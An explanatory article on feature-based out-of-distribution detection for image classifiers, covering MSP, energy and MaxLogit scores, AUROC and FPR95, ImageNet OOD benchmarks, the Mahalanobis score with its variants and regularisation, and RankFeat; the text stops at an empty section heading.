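# Feature-based out-of-distribution detectors: the Mahalanobis score, RankFeat and their dependence on the training run

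## What an out-of-distribution detector reads from a trained classifier

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes, even if the picture belongs to none of them. Out-of-distribution detection adds a separate score that a system can use to reject such pictures. Pictures from the training classes are called in-distribution (ID), and pictures from none of them are called out-of-distribution (OOD).

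Without such a score, the network still assigns an unfamiliar input to one of its known classes, often with high confidence. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, describe a classifier that labels a crab as "clapping", although its training data had nothing to do with crabs. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a handwritten-digit classifier, which gave its predicted digit an average probability of 91%. Their paper also gave the task its name, according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021).

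Whether a picture is ID or OOD depends on what it shows, not on its quality. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) point out in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark covering about forty detection methods, that a blurred photograph of a dog is still ID for a classifier with dogs among its training classes. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) state in *In or Out?* that a picture is OOD only if no object from a training class appears anywhere in it, including the background.

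### From the image to the class scores

The usual network for this research is ResNet-50, one of a family of networks that He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, introduced. It takes in an image of 224 × 224 pixels. Its last convolutional stage puts out a feature map, a block of 2,048 channels, each of them a 7 × 7 grid of numbers. Average pooling, a step that *Network In Network* (2013) proposed, then replaces each grid with its mean. What remains is a vector of 2,048 numbers, the penultimate features (some papers say "pre-logit" features). A final linear layer turns this vector $h$ into 1,000 raw class scores, the logits:

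$$z = W^\top h + b$$

Here $W$ holds one column of weights per class, and $b$ holds one constant per class. The last step, softmax, exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results to give probabilities.

Pooling, the linear layer and softmax each discard information. Pooling removes the position of whatever the channels responded to. The linear layer maps 2,048 dimensions to 1,000, so the feature vector can move in at least 1,048 independent directions without changing any logit. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that altered images drastically while changing their features only in these directions. The resulting images looked nothing like the training data, but the classifier still gave them the same confident labels. Softmax discards the overall level of the logits, because adding the same number to all of them leaves every probability unchanged.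 A detector that reads the features avoids these last two losses. However, as Wang and colleagues also point out, a score computed from features alone doesn't use $W$, so it misses what the network has learned about which directions separate the classes.

Detectors take their input from different points along this path. Logit-based detectors use the logits or the softmax probabilities, while feature-based detectors use earlier features. The Mahalanobis score measures the distance from the penultimate features to the nearest class mean, and nearest-neighbour methods (KNN) measure the distance to individual training examples. RankFeat works on an earlier feature map, removing its strongest component before the network computes the logits.

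All of these methods are post-hoc, meaning they work on a trained classifier without changing its weights. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, prefer them for a practical reason: the best classifiers are pretrained on very large datasets, some of them not public, and few users could repeat that training with a detector in mind. However, a post-hoc detector is limited to the features that the training produced.

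A detector consists of a score and a threshold. The threshold is normally set using ID data alone, because nobody knows in advance which OOD inputs will appear. A common choice is a threshold that accepts 95% of held-out ID images.

### Three scores from the logits

Write $z_1, \dots, z_K$ for the logits of one image. The three standard logit-based scores are the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the maximum logit (MaxLogit) and the negative energy:

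$$\text{MSP} = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad \text{MaxLogit} = \max_k z_k, \qquad -E = \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

In this form a high value means a familiar-looking image. Some papers flip the sign, which changes nothing of substance.

Suppose a network with three classes outputs logits of 5, 2 and 1. Their exponentials are 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 158.5. MSP is 148.4 / 158.5 = 0.936, MaxLogit is 5, and the negative energy is log 158.5 = 5.07. Subtracting 3 from every logit gives 2, −1 and −2. MSP is still 0.936, but MaxLogit drops to 2 and the negative energy to 2.07. If OOD images tend to produce lower logits for all classes, the difference shows up in MaxLogit and the negative energy but not in MSP.

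*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) proposed the energy score and showed that the log of the maximum softmax probability (MSP) equals the energy $E$ plus the maximum logit. For in-distribution images, the energy tends to be lower and the maximum logit higher, so the two partly cancel. In the paper's example, a network trained on small pictures of animals and vehicles gives an MSP of 1.0 to one of its own test images and 0.99 to a photographed house number, but their negative energies are 11.19 and 7.11.

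MaxLogit addresses a different weakness of MSP. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, observed that large datasets contain many classes that look alike, so a classifier may split its probability between them on an ordinary image. If the second logit in the example rises from 2 to 5, as might happen with two similar breeds of dog, MSP falls to 0.50, which suggests an out-of-distribution image, while MaxLogit stays at 5.

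MaxLogit and energy seldom differ by much, because the largest logit dominates the sum of exponentials. *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable* (Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski) shows both as a single line in its plot over the course of training, because their curves almost coincide.

### AUROC and FPR95

AUROC and FPR95 measure how well a score separates ID from OOD images. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen OOD image as more unusual than a randomly chosen ID image. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. FPR95 is the share of OOD images that the detector accepts as ID when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID images, so lower is better.

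Suppose a detector scores 20 ID images and 10 OOD images, with high scores again meaning familiar. Fifteen ID images score 8, four score 5 and one scores 2. Four OOD images score 6 and six score 1. This gives 200 pairs of one ID image and one OOD image. The four OOD images at 6 each rank below fifteen ID images, which makes 60 correct pairs, and the six at 1 each rank below all twenty, which makes 120. AUROC is therefore 180 / 200, or 90%. For FPR95, the threshold must let 19 of the 20 ID images through, so it is just below 5. Four of the ten OOD images also pass, so FPR95 is 40% even though AUROC is 90%.

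FPR95 and AUROC can rank detectors differently. With images of house numbers as the OOD data, Liu and colleagues found that replacing MSP with the energy score improved FPR95 from 48.5% to 35.6% but worsened AUROC from 91.9% to 91.0%.

Papers define FPR95 differently depending on which class they count as "positive". Liu and colleagues use ID images, so their 95% is the share of ID images accepted. Zhang and colleagues count OOD images as positive, so a 95% true positive rate means catching 95% of the OOD images. In the example above, that requires a threshold higher than 6, which wrongly rejects five of the twenty ID images and gives the same detector an FPR95 of 25% instead of 40%. AUROC is the same under both conventions, as Hendrycks and Gimpel noted. From here on, FPR95 means the percentage of OOD images accepted when 95% of ID images are accepted.

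### The test sets

Small-scale experiments mostly train on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of animals and vehicles, or on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Each can serve as the OOD set for the other. SVHN, a dataset of house numbers from street photographs, is another common OOD set for both. Large-scale experiments train on ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes and 1.28 million training images.

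The scale of the benchmark matters even for the simplest scores. On CIFAR-10, Hendrycks and colleagues found nearly the same average AUROC for MSP (90.08%) and MaxLogit (90.22%). On ImageNet-1K, with texture images as the OOD data, the AUROC was 80% for MSP and 87% for MaxLogit.

Benchmarks divide OOD sets into near-OOD, which are hard to tell from the training classes, and far-OOD, which are easier. For a CIFAR-10 network, Zhang and colleagues sorted OOD sets by content. They classed CIFAR-100 as near because it also shows distinct objects, and SVHN as far. This approach did not work for ImageNet, whose thousand classes cover so much of the visual world, so they sorted its OOD sets by how badly existing detectors did on them. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each of the older OOD sets and counted those that contained an ImageNet-1K object.

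| OOD set for ImageNet-1K | Group | Content | Images | Share that is really ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | near | 980 categories from the larger ImageNet-21K | 49,000 | 41.6% |
| NINCO | near | 64 classes, every image checked by hand | 5,879 | none intended |
| iNaturalist | far | 110 plant species | 10,000 | 2.5% |
| Textures | far | 47 surface patterns | 5,640 | 25.6% |
| OpenImage-O | far | varied photographs, selected one by one | 17,632 | 4.9% |

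Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) introduced SSB-hard in *Open-Set Recognition*, using categories close in meaning to the ImageNet-1K classes. Some of these categories overlap with the training classes. For example, SSB-hard includes "rainbow lorikeet", and "lorikeet" is a training class. A perfect detector would accept such images as in-distribution (ID), but these would count as errors and give it an FPR95 of around 40%. Part of the difficulty of SSB-hard therefore comes from mislabelling. Textures has the same problem on a smaller scale, since its striped images often show zebras, which are also a training class. Wang and colleagues removed four patterns from Textures, but about 20% of the remaining 5,160 images are still ID.

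These errors affect some networks more than others. Bitterwolf and colleagues show a photograph of a flying fox, which is not an ImageNet-1K class, with oranges in the background. The stronger of two classifiers recognised the oranges, which are an ID class, but the evaluation counted its confidence as a mistake. The weaker one guessed wrong with low confidence, which counted as a correct rejection. The same researchers built NINCO to avoid this problem, so it is the safer dataset for comparing good networks.

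### Another seed or another recipe

Vaze and colleagues found that more accurate classifiers tend to be a better basis for a detector. The correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.95 across small datasets and 0.99 within the ResNet family on ImageNet, tested on SSB-hard. They reasoned that training on class probabilities should push a network towards confidence that matches its error rate, and that a more accurate network should get closer to that ideal, making low confidence a better sign of an unknown class. This explanation is plausible for MSP, but it concerns only the class probabilities and gives no reason to expect well-placed feature vectors.

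Later results weaken the expectation further. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) ran 21 detectors on each of 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but in different ways. Average AUROC rose with accuracy up to the standard network's 76.2% and then fell slightly. The decline is weak (a rank correlation of −0.08), so, cautiously read, accuracy above that baseline predicts almost nothing. A single detector can do much worse on the more accurate network. When Müller and Hein compared two large networks using the Mahalanobis score on NINCO, the network with 87.1% accuracy had an FPR95 of 58.2%, while the one with 84.5% accuracy had 31.3%.

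Discussions of such gaps often mix two kinds of variation. The first is a change of training recipe, which covers deliberate choices of data, architecture, loss, augmentation (random alterations of the training images), regularisation and length of training. Krumpl and colleagues varied the recipe while keeping architecture and data fixed. Müller and Hein's two networks also differ in architecture, so comparing them cannot show which choice caused the gap.

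The other kind is a change of seed, the arbitrary number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. Szyc and colleagues trained each of two architectures with ten different seeds and changed nothing else. Accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points, while the results of feature-based detectors varied far more.

Separating the effect of the training recipe from that of the random seed requires several networks per recipe, which takes a lot of compute. Zhang and colleagues report results for post-hoc detectors from three training runs on CIFAR, but from a single downloaded network per architecture on ImageNet-1K. Comparisons with one network per recipe, however many recipes they cover, cannot show how much of a given gap a change of seed alone would have produced.

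Two equally accurate networks can differ greatly as bases for a detector. Accuracy depends only on which logit is largest for each ID image, whereas the Mahalanobis score depends on the values of all 2,048 features for both ID and OOD images.

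## How the Mahalanobis score is computed

The Mahalanobis distance is an old statistical measure of how far a point lies from the centre of a group, relative to the group's spread in each direction. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, turned it into an OOD detector for trained classifiers. An image counts as unfamiliar if its features lie far from the centre of every training class. The simplest version uses only the penultimate features and has five steps:

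1. Run every training image through the network, and keep its feature vector $h_i$ and its class label $y_i$.
2. Average the vectors of each class $k$ to get the class mean $\mu_k$.
3. Subtract from each vector its own class mean, and pool these deviations from all classes into one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the tied covariance.
4. Invert $\Sigma$.
5. For a new image with features $h$, compute the squared distance $d_k(h)$ to every class mean and take the smallest.

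With $N$ training images, $N_k$ of them in class $k$, the formulas are

$$\mu_k = \frac{1}{N_k}\sum_{i:\,y_i=k} h_i, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k}\sum_{i:\,y_i=k}(h_i-\mu_k)(h_i-\mu_k)^\top$$

$$d_k(h) = (h-\mu_k)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu_k), \qquad \text{score}(h) = \min_k d_k(h)$$

A high value here means an unusual image, the reverse of the logit-based scores above.

Because step 3 removes the class means first, $\Sigma$ describes only how images of the same class differ from one another. Pooling the classes also helps because a separate covariance matrix for each class would have no inverse. ImageNet-1K has about 1,280 training images per class, so each matrix would have a rank of at most 1,279, while ResNet-50 has 2,048 penultimate features. The pooled matrix is estimated from all 1.28 million images.

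### The Gaussian model behind the distance

The formula follows from a model of how features arise. Suppose the features of each class follow a multivariate normal (Gaussian) distribution, and suppose all classes have the same covariance matrix. For a network with $D$ features, the log-density of $h$ under class $k$ is then

$$\log p(h \mid k) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,d_k(h) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det\Sigma - \tfrac{D}{2}\log 2\pi$$

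The last two terms are the same for every class and every image, so the class with the smallest distance has the highest density. A large minimum distance means that $h$ is improbable under every class.

Lee and colleagues had a reason to expect such features from an ordinary classifier. Under the same two assumptions, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each class given $h$. Expanding the distance gives

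$$d_k(h) = h^\top\Sigma^{-1}h - 2\mu_k^\top\Sigma^{-1}h + \mu_k^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_k$$

The first term doesn't depend on the class, so it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to one. This leaves a softmax over linear scores with weights $\Sigma^{-1}\mu_k$ and constants $-\tfrac{1}{2}\mu_k^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_k + \log\pi_k$, where $\pi_k$ is the share of class $k$ in the data. Since Gaussian classes with a tied covariance lead to a softmax classifier, Lee and colleagues suggested that the features of a trained softmax classifier "might also follow" such a distribution.

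A softmax classifier doesn't imply that the features are Gaussian with a shared covariance, because many other feature distributions also lead to a softmax. As support for the Gaussian assumption, the same paper reports that assigning test images to the nearest class mean in Mahalanobis distance matched the network's own accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. But that experiment can't check the term $h^\top\Sigma^{-1}h$, which strongly affects the size of the distance without affecting the choice of class.

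Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, called the tied covariance implausible. The last layer compares features with class weights by inner products, so the classes tend to spread out from the origin like spokes. Each class is then stretched along its own direction, so no single covariance matrix fits them all. The later section on feature norms covers how far real networks depart from the two assumptions.

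### Low-variance directions weigh most

The distance becomes easier to read in the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$, the perpendicular directions along which the within-class deviations are uncorrelated. Write $v_j$ for the eigenvectors and $\lambda_j$ for the eigenvalues, which are the variances along them. Then

$$d_k(h) = \sum_{j=1}^{D} \frac{\left(v_j^\top(h-\mu_k)\right)^2}{\lambda_j}$$

The Mahalanobis score divides each squared deviation by the variance in its direction. If one direction has a hundredth of the variance of another, a deviation of the same size along it adds a hundred times as much to the score.

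Take a network with two features and two equally common classes, A with mean (0, 0) and B with mean (4, 0). The tied covariance is diag(1, 0.01), so the within-class variance is 1 along the first feature and 0.01 along the second. A new image has features (0.5, 0.5). Its squared distances are

$$d_A = \frac{0.5^2}{1} + \frac{0.5^2}{0.01} = 0.25 + 25 = 25.25, \qquad d_B = \frac{3.5^2}{1} + \frac{0.5^2}{0.01} = 12.25 + 25 = 37.25$$

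Class A is nearer, so the score is 25.25. The second feature contributes 25 to the distance from each class, so it has no effect on the classification. The softmax built from this model gives that feature a weight of zero and assigns the image to class A with a probability of 99.8%, so MSP would accept the image. A detector based on ordinary Euclidean distance would also accept it, since about half of class A's own images lie farther from the class mean than this image does.

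If the Gaussian model holds, the squared distance of an image from its own class mean follows a chi-square distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are features. With two features, 95% of squared distances are below 5.99. The image's squared distance of 25.25 is far above this cutoff, so the Mahalanobis detector rejects it.

Scale matters here, though. With 2,048 features the same model gives ID images an average squared distance of 2,048, a standard deviation of 64 and a 95% cutoff of about 2,154. An extra 25 from a single direction would then be less than half a standard deviation, and easy to miss. (In practice the cutoff comes from held-out ID images, because real features are not Gaussian enough for the chi-square table.)

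As in the example, Kamoi and Kobayashi found that the directions most useful for classification were not the most useful for detection in a real network, a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with 512 penultimate features. A linear classifier using only the nine highest-variance directions reached 94.1% accuracy, the same as with all 512, while one using the other 503 reached 20.5%. The Mahalanobis score detected SVHN images better on those 503 directions, with an AUROC of 94.1%, than on the top nine, with 88.1%. Its AUROC on all 512 was 93.9%.

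The classification and detection tests used slightly different directions because only the detection test subtracted the class means before computing its directions. Kamoi and Kobayashi also ran the detection test with a single Gaussian for all the training data, ignoring the labels, and the low-variance directions again reached 93.9%. The score therefore depended little on the classes for this pair of datasets.

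That result came from one network and one far-OOD set. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz ran a similar test in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2026), using newer image models with ImageNet-1K as the ID data. They added directions gradually, starting from either the highest or the lowest variance. Some models came close to their best FPR95 with a few high-variance directions, while others needed most of the directions. One vision transformer (ViT), a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, got its best result mainly from low-variance directions. The directions that reveal OOD images therefore differ between networks, but the formula always weights directions by inverse variance.

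### The original detector used several layers

The five steps above are only the core of what Lee and colleagues proposed. Their full detector computed a score at the end of every block of the network, with separate class means and a separate tied covariance for each layer. At each layer it first changed the image $x$ slightly:

$$\hat{x} = x - \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x\, d_{\hat{k}}(x)\right)$$

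Here $\hat{k}$ is the nearest class and $\varepsilon$ is a small step size. Every pixel moves by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that shortens the distance. This step usually shortens the distance more for ID images than for OOD images, which widens the gap between them. The detector then computes a weighted sum of the layer scores, with weights learned by logistic regression on examples of ID and OOD images.

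The paper tested each addition on a 34-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the OOD data:

| Detector | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 89.9% | 67.5% |
| Mahalanobis, penultimate features only | 93.9% | 45.5% |
| with input perturbation | 98.3% | 7.7% |
| with several layers | 98.4% | 8.6% |
| with both | 99.1% | 3.6% |

Most of the improvement over MSP came from the two additions, and both had settings tuned on OOD images. The validation set held 1,000 images from each pair of ID and OOD datasets, so the detector was tuned on SVHN images before it was tested on SVHN. When Lee and colleagues instead tuned on adversarial examples, which are ID images altered to fool the classifier, FPR95 on SVHN rose from 3.6% to 24.2%. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, it rose from 8.1% to 58.1%.

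Later work mostly kept only the penultimate layer, mainly because weighting the other layers requires OOD samples. Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) explicitly give this reason for dropping the other layers in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, and Müller and Hein describe the same change across the field. Zhang and colleagues list the two versions separately in their benchmark, as MDS (penultimate layer) and MDSEns (several layers).

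The original method is also slow, because it needs a gradient and another pass through the network for every layer it scores. *XOOD* (2022), which proposes a faster detector, measured an increase in inference time of roughly 1,300% in one test and 1,800% in another.

The penultimate layer is not necessarily the best place to measure the distance. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023), in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, tested the choice on chest X-rays. They computed a score after every operation of an 18-layer ResNet, using a separate covariance matrix for each class instead of a tied one. When they pasted grey squares or white rings onto the scans, the best depth for detection differed between the two shapes. Tuning the layer weights for one shape worsened detection of the other.

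The next tests used real differences between scans. One group of networks was trained on scans without medical devices and had to flag scans showing a pacemaker. The other was trained on men's scans and had to flag women's.

| Score on the 18-layer ResNet | AUROC, pacemakers | AUROC, unseen sex |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 58.4% | 57.0% |
| Mahalanobis, last hidden layer | 57.1% | 55.6% |
| Mahalanobis, sum over all layers | 64.5% | 64.3% |
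| Mahalanobis, sum without the last hidden layer | 71.4% | 70.3% |
| Mahalanobis, best single layer | 75.1% | 72.2% |

The bottom row is an upper bound because finding the best layer requires the OOD images. The row above it doesn't use them and still beats the last hidden layer by more than 14 points. Anthony and Kamnitsas suggest running several detectors at different depths and rejecting a scan if any one of them rejects it. This raised balanced accuracy over both tasks to 71.4%, from 68.1% for the best weighted sum. But they chose the thresholds on the same OOD tasks, so the original tuning problem returns.

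Using several layers also worked better on *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a broader medical benchmark, where MDSEns ranked first overall and MDS fourth. MDSEns did best where the images differed in general appearance as well as content, and much worse on a test set where only the content differed. Early layers are therefore useful for detecting a different scanner or a foreign object. The medical results give little reason to prefer them for detecting a new class photographed in the same style, which is the usual near-OOD problem on ImageNet.

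### The relative Mahalanobis score

Near-OOD images are also hard to detect within the penultimate layer. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, examined a network trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data. OOD images lay clearly farther from the class means than ID images did along the 120 directions with the highest variance, but about equally far on average along the others. Those other directions still added random variation to the total distance, and the AUROC was only 75.0%.

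The proposed remedy is to fit a second Gaussian, with mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$, to all the training features without regard to class. The relative score subtracts the distance under this background model:

$$r_k(h) = d_k(h) - d_0(h), \qquad d_0(h) = (h-\mu_0)^\top\Sigma_0^{-1}(h-\mu_0), \qquad \text{score}(h) = \min_k r_k(h)$$

It amounts to a likelihood ratio. Subtracting the two Gaussian log-densities gives

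$$\log\frac{p_k(h)}{p_0(h)} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,r_k(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{\det\Sigma_0}{\det\Sigma}$$

The last term is constant, so a low relative score means that one class fits the features much better than the training set as a whole does.

Subtracting $d_0$ helps because $\Sigma_0$ equals $\Sigma$ plus the spread of the class means. If all class means coincide along a direction that is uncorrelated with the rest, both models have the same mean and variance there, so its contributions to $d_k$ and $d_0$ cancel. Along a direction that separates the classes, the background variance is larger, so the subtraction removes less.

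Ren and colleagues checked this in a simulation with 1,024 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 0.25. On the first feature, the two ID classes had means of −1 and 1, and the OOD points were centred on −3 and 3. The other features had the same distribution for ID and OOD points. A typical OOD point is 2 away from the nearest class mean, which adds (2/0.25)² = 64 to its squared distance. The other 1,023 features add about 1,023 to the squared distance of every point, with a standard deviation of about 45. This noise partly hides the added 64, and the plain score had an AUROC of 83.1%. Subtracting the background cancelled the noise and raised the AUROC to 100%.

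On real data the gains were smaller. The relative score raised the AUROC from 74.9% to 81.0% for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, and from 88.5% to 89.7% with the two datasets swapped. MSP scored 80.1% and 89.3% on the same tasks. The paper reports no spread over seeds, so the relative score's lead of less than one point over MSP is weak evidence that it is better. The relative score did worse than the plain score on a vision transformer pretrained on a larger dataset and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, reaching 93.1% against 94.4%.

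The relative score was steadier during training, at least in one experiment. Ren and colleagues trained a network to classify bacterial DNA and tested it on unfamiliar bacteria. Between steps 50,000 and 500,000, its test accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.7%, while the plain score's AUROC fell from 66.2% to 53.1%. The relative score improved along with accuracy and then levelled off.

The subtraction has a price, which the two-feature example makes visible. The background model for classes A and B has mean (2, 0) and covariance diag(5, 0.01), so

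$$d_0 = \frac{1.5^2}{5} + \frac{0.5^2}{0.01} = 25.45, \qquad r_A = 25.25 - 25.45 = -0.20$$

The average relative score of training images under this model is about zero, so the image the plain score rejected now looks ordinary. Whether that is a loss depends on the OOD data. The background distance $d_0$ is the label-free score that reached 93.9% on SVHN in the experiment by Kamoi and Kobayashi, but only 52.9%, close to chance, on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 for Ren and colleagues. Subtracting $d_0$ removes useful information in the first case and mostly noise in the second.

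### Cost, regularisation and hidden settings

The detector needs little memory for a network the size of ResNet-50. The inverse covariance matrix has 2,048 × 2,048, or about 4.2 million, entries, which take up 17 megabytes at four bytes each. The thousand class means take up another 8 megabytes. A nearest-neighbour detector that stores the features of every ImageNet-1K training image needs over 10 gigabytes.

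Inverting the $D \times D$ covariance matrix takes time proportional to $D^3$, but this is done only once. Scoring $N$ images takes time proportional to $ND^2$, according to *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (2025). In *A Functional Data Perspective and Baseline On Multi-Layer Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), classification and Mahalanobis scoring together took 1.18 times as long as a plain forward pass for ResNet-50 and 2.12 times as long for a vision transformer.

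Without pooling the features first, the time and memory needed to compute the score grow quickly. *Dimensionality Reduction and Nearest Neighbors for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) tried the raw internal features of a network that outlines organs in MRI scans. Computing the inverse covariance matrix took about 2.6 hours, and storing it took 75.5 gigabytes. The distances were also useless for detection, because new ID scans averaged 1.47 billion and OOD scans 1.52 billion, while training scans averaged about 1,200. This probably happened because there were far more features than training scans. The estimated variance is then close to zero in most directions, and dividing by it turns small deviations into enormous ones.

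Regularisation prevents this by raising the smallest eigenvalues or leaving them out. The simplest form adds a constant $C$ to every diagonal entry of $\Sigma$. As *COMBOOD* (2026) notes, $C = 0$ gives the standard Mahalanobis distance, and a very large $C$ gives roughly a rescaled Euclidean distance. Shrinkage mixes $\Sigma$ with a multiple of the identity matrix $I$ that has the same total variance:

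$$\Sigma_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\Sigma + \alpha\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}{D}\,I$$

The Ledoit–Wolf method estimates the best $\alpha$ from the training features. *MM++* (2026), a multi-layer detector, uses it at every layer. The pseudoinverse instead ignores directions with zero variance, but *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) warns that this may hurt detection. *ReMaD* (2026) keeps only the highest-variance directions, up to 95% of the total variance, arguing that the rest mostly magnify noise.

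These choices can change whether the detector accepts an image. In the two-feature example, adding $C = 0.1$ raises the variances to 1.1 and 0.11, and the distance to class A drops from 25.25 to 2.50. The detector now accepts the image, even with the 95% cutoff recalculated for the new matrix. Keeping 95% of the variance would discard the second feature and leave a distance of 0.25. Regularisation thus reduces the influence of the same low-variance directions that let Kamoi and Kobayashi detect the SVHN images.

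The covariance estimate matters most when training data are scarce. With the full training sets, Tajwar and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis score beat ODIN, a logit-based detector that also perturbs its input, on 12 of 16 pairs of ID and OOD datasets. With a tenth of the training data, it beat ODIN on only 3, which they attribute to the difficulty of estimating the covariance. Lee and colleagues had reported that their full detector still performed well with little data, but they used a separate validation set to determine its layer weights.

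Müller and Hein describe the penultimate-layer score as "hyperparameter-free". This is true compared with the original detector, since there are no layer weights to learn and no step size or number of neighbours to choose. The description holds as long as $\Sigma$ has a stable inverse. If $\Sigma$ needs regularising, $C$, $\alpha$ or the number of directions kept becomes a hyperparameter, and two implementations of the Mahalanobis score can give different results on the same features.

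## How RankFeat removes the strongest component of a feature map

RankFeat (Song, Sebe and Wang, 2022) alters the feature map of each image separately and then computes an ordinary energy score. It subtracts the best approximation of the feature map that can be formed by multiplying one pattern over the channels by one pattern over the positions. It needs no class means, covariance matrix or other statistics of the training set.

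The "Rank" in RankFeat means matrix rank, the number of independent rows or columns in a matrix. In a rank-1 matrix, every column is a multiple of the same vector. Unlike RankFeat, some detectors with similar names or methods involve sorting. ASH, an activation-shaping method, sorts an image's activations by size and sets those below a chosen percentile to zero. *RankOOD* (Denipitiyage, Karunanayake and colleagues, 2025) sorts the classes by their logits. ID images of one class tend to have the same runner-up classes in the same order, so the method trains a network to strengthen that order and flags images that deviate from it.

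### From the feature map to the score

RankFeat writes each channel of the feature map as one row of a matrix $X$. For the last stage of ResNet-50, $X$ has $D = 2{,}048$ rows for the channels and $P = 49$ columns for the positions. The singular value decomposition (SVD) splits this matrix into a sum of rank-1 matrices:

$$X = \sum_i s_i\,u_i v_i^\top, \qquad s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$$

Each $u_i$ is a pattern over the channels and each $v_i$ a pattern over the positions. All of these vectors have length one, so the singular value $s_i$ alone gives the strength of a component. RankFeat subtracts the first component and keeps the rest:

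$$X' = X - s_1 u_1 v_1^\top$$

The remaining layers then process $X'$ in place of the original feature map. After the last stage of ResNet-50, these layers are average pooling and the linear layer. The RankFeat score is the negative energy of the resulting logits $z'$, $\log\sum_k e^{z'_k}$. A high score again means that the image looks familiar.

RankFeat is therefore a hybrid, a logit-based score computed on altered features. Unlike the Mahalanobis score, it uses the weights of the last layer. A system can still take its class prediction from the original logits and use the altered ones only for detection.

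Take a feature map with two channels and two positions, and a linear layer with identity weights and no constants:

$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad X' = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Average pooling turns $X$ into the features (1.5, 0.5). These are also the logits, and their negative energy is 1.81. The singular values of $X$ are 3 and 1. Subtracting the first component, which has singular value 3, changes the logits to (0, 0.5) and lowers the negative energy to 0.97. It also changes the predicted class from the first to the second.

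Now take a second image with the same total activation, spread more evenly: 2.2 and 1.8 on the diagonal instead of 3 and 1. Its negative energy falls from 1.70 to 1.24. The plain energy score ranks the first image as the more familiar of the two, while RankFeat ranks it as the less familiar. If OOD images tend to have one dominant component, RankFeat corrects the order. (The predicted class flips in the second image too, but only because a single component remains. A feature map from ResNet-50 can have up to 49.)

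### Power iteration and fusion

A full SVD computes every component, although RankFeat needs only the first. Power iteration finds it more cheaply. It starts from a random vector $v$ over the positions and repeats two steps:

$$u \leftarrow \frac{Xv}{\lVert Xv\rVert}, \qquad v \leftarrow \frac{X^\top u}{\lVert X^\top u\rVert}$$

At the end, $s_1 = u^\top X v$. Each round shrinks the second component relative to the first by a factor of $(s_2/s_1)^2$. That factor is 1/9 for the first example image but only about 2/3 for the second, so the method converges slowly when the two largest singular values are close. (The formula in the original paper swaps the names of $u$ and $v$.)

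In the timing test by Song and colleagues, the full SVD took 18.0 milliseconds per image and 20 rounds of power iteration took 9.2. The average FPR95 was nearly the same, at 39.69% with the full SVD and 39.75% with 20 rounds of power iteration. With five rounds, it rose to 41.36%.

RankFeat can also alter the output of Block 3, the stage before the last. The altered map then passes through the whole of Block 4 before pooling. The fused version averages the logits $z'$ from the Block 4 alteration and $z''$ from the Block 3 alteration, and takes the energy of the average:

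$$\text{score} = \log\sum_k \exp\!\left(\frac{z'_k + z''_k}{2}\right)$$

The two alterations are made separately. In the detectors code library, which includes RankFeat, each one starts from an unaltered pass through the network, so fusion requires a second decomposition and at least one more pass through Block 4.

Altering the feature map at an earlier stage makes detection worse. When Song and colleagues altered the output of Block 1, the average FPR95 was 76.7%, and for Block 2 it was 73.2%, compared with 71.0% for the energy score with no alteration.

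### Evidence for a dominant component in OOD images

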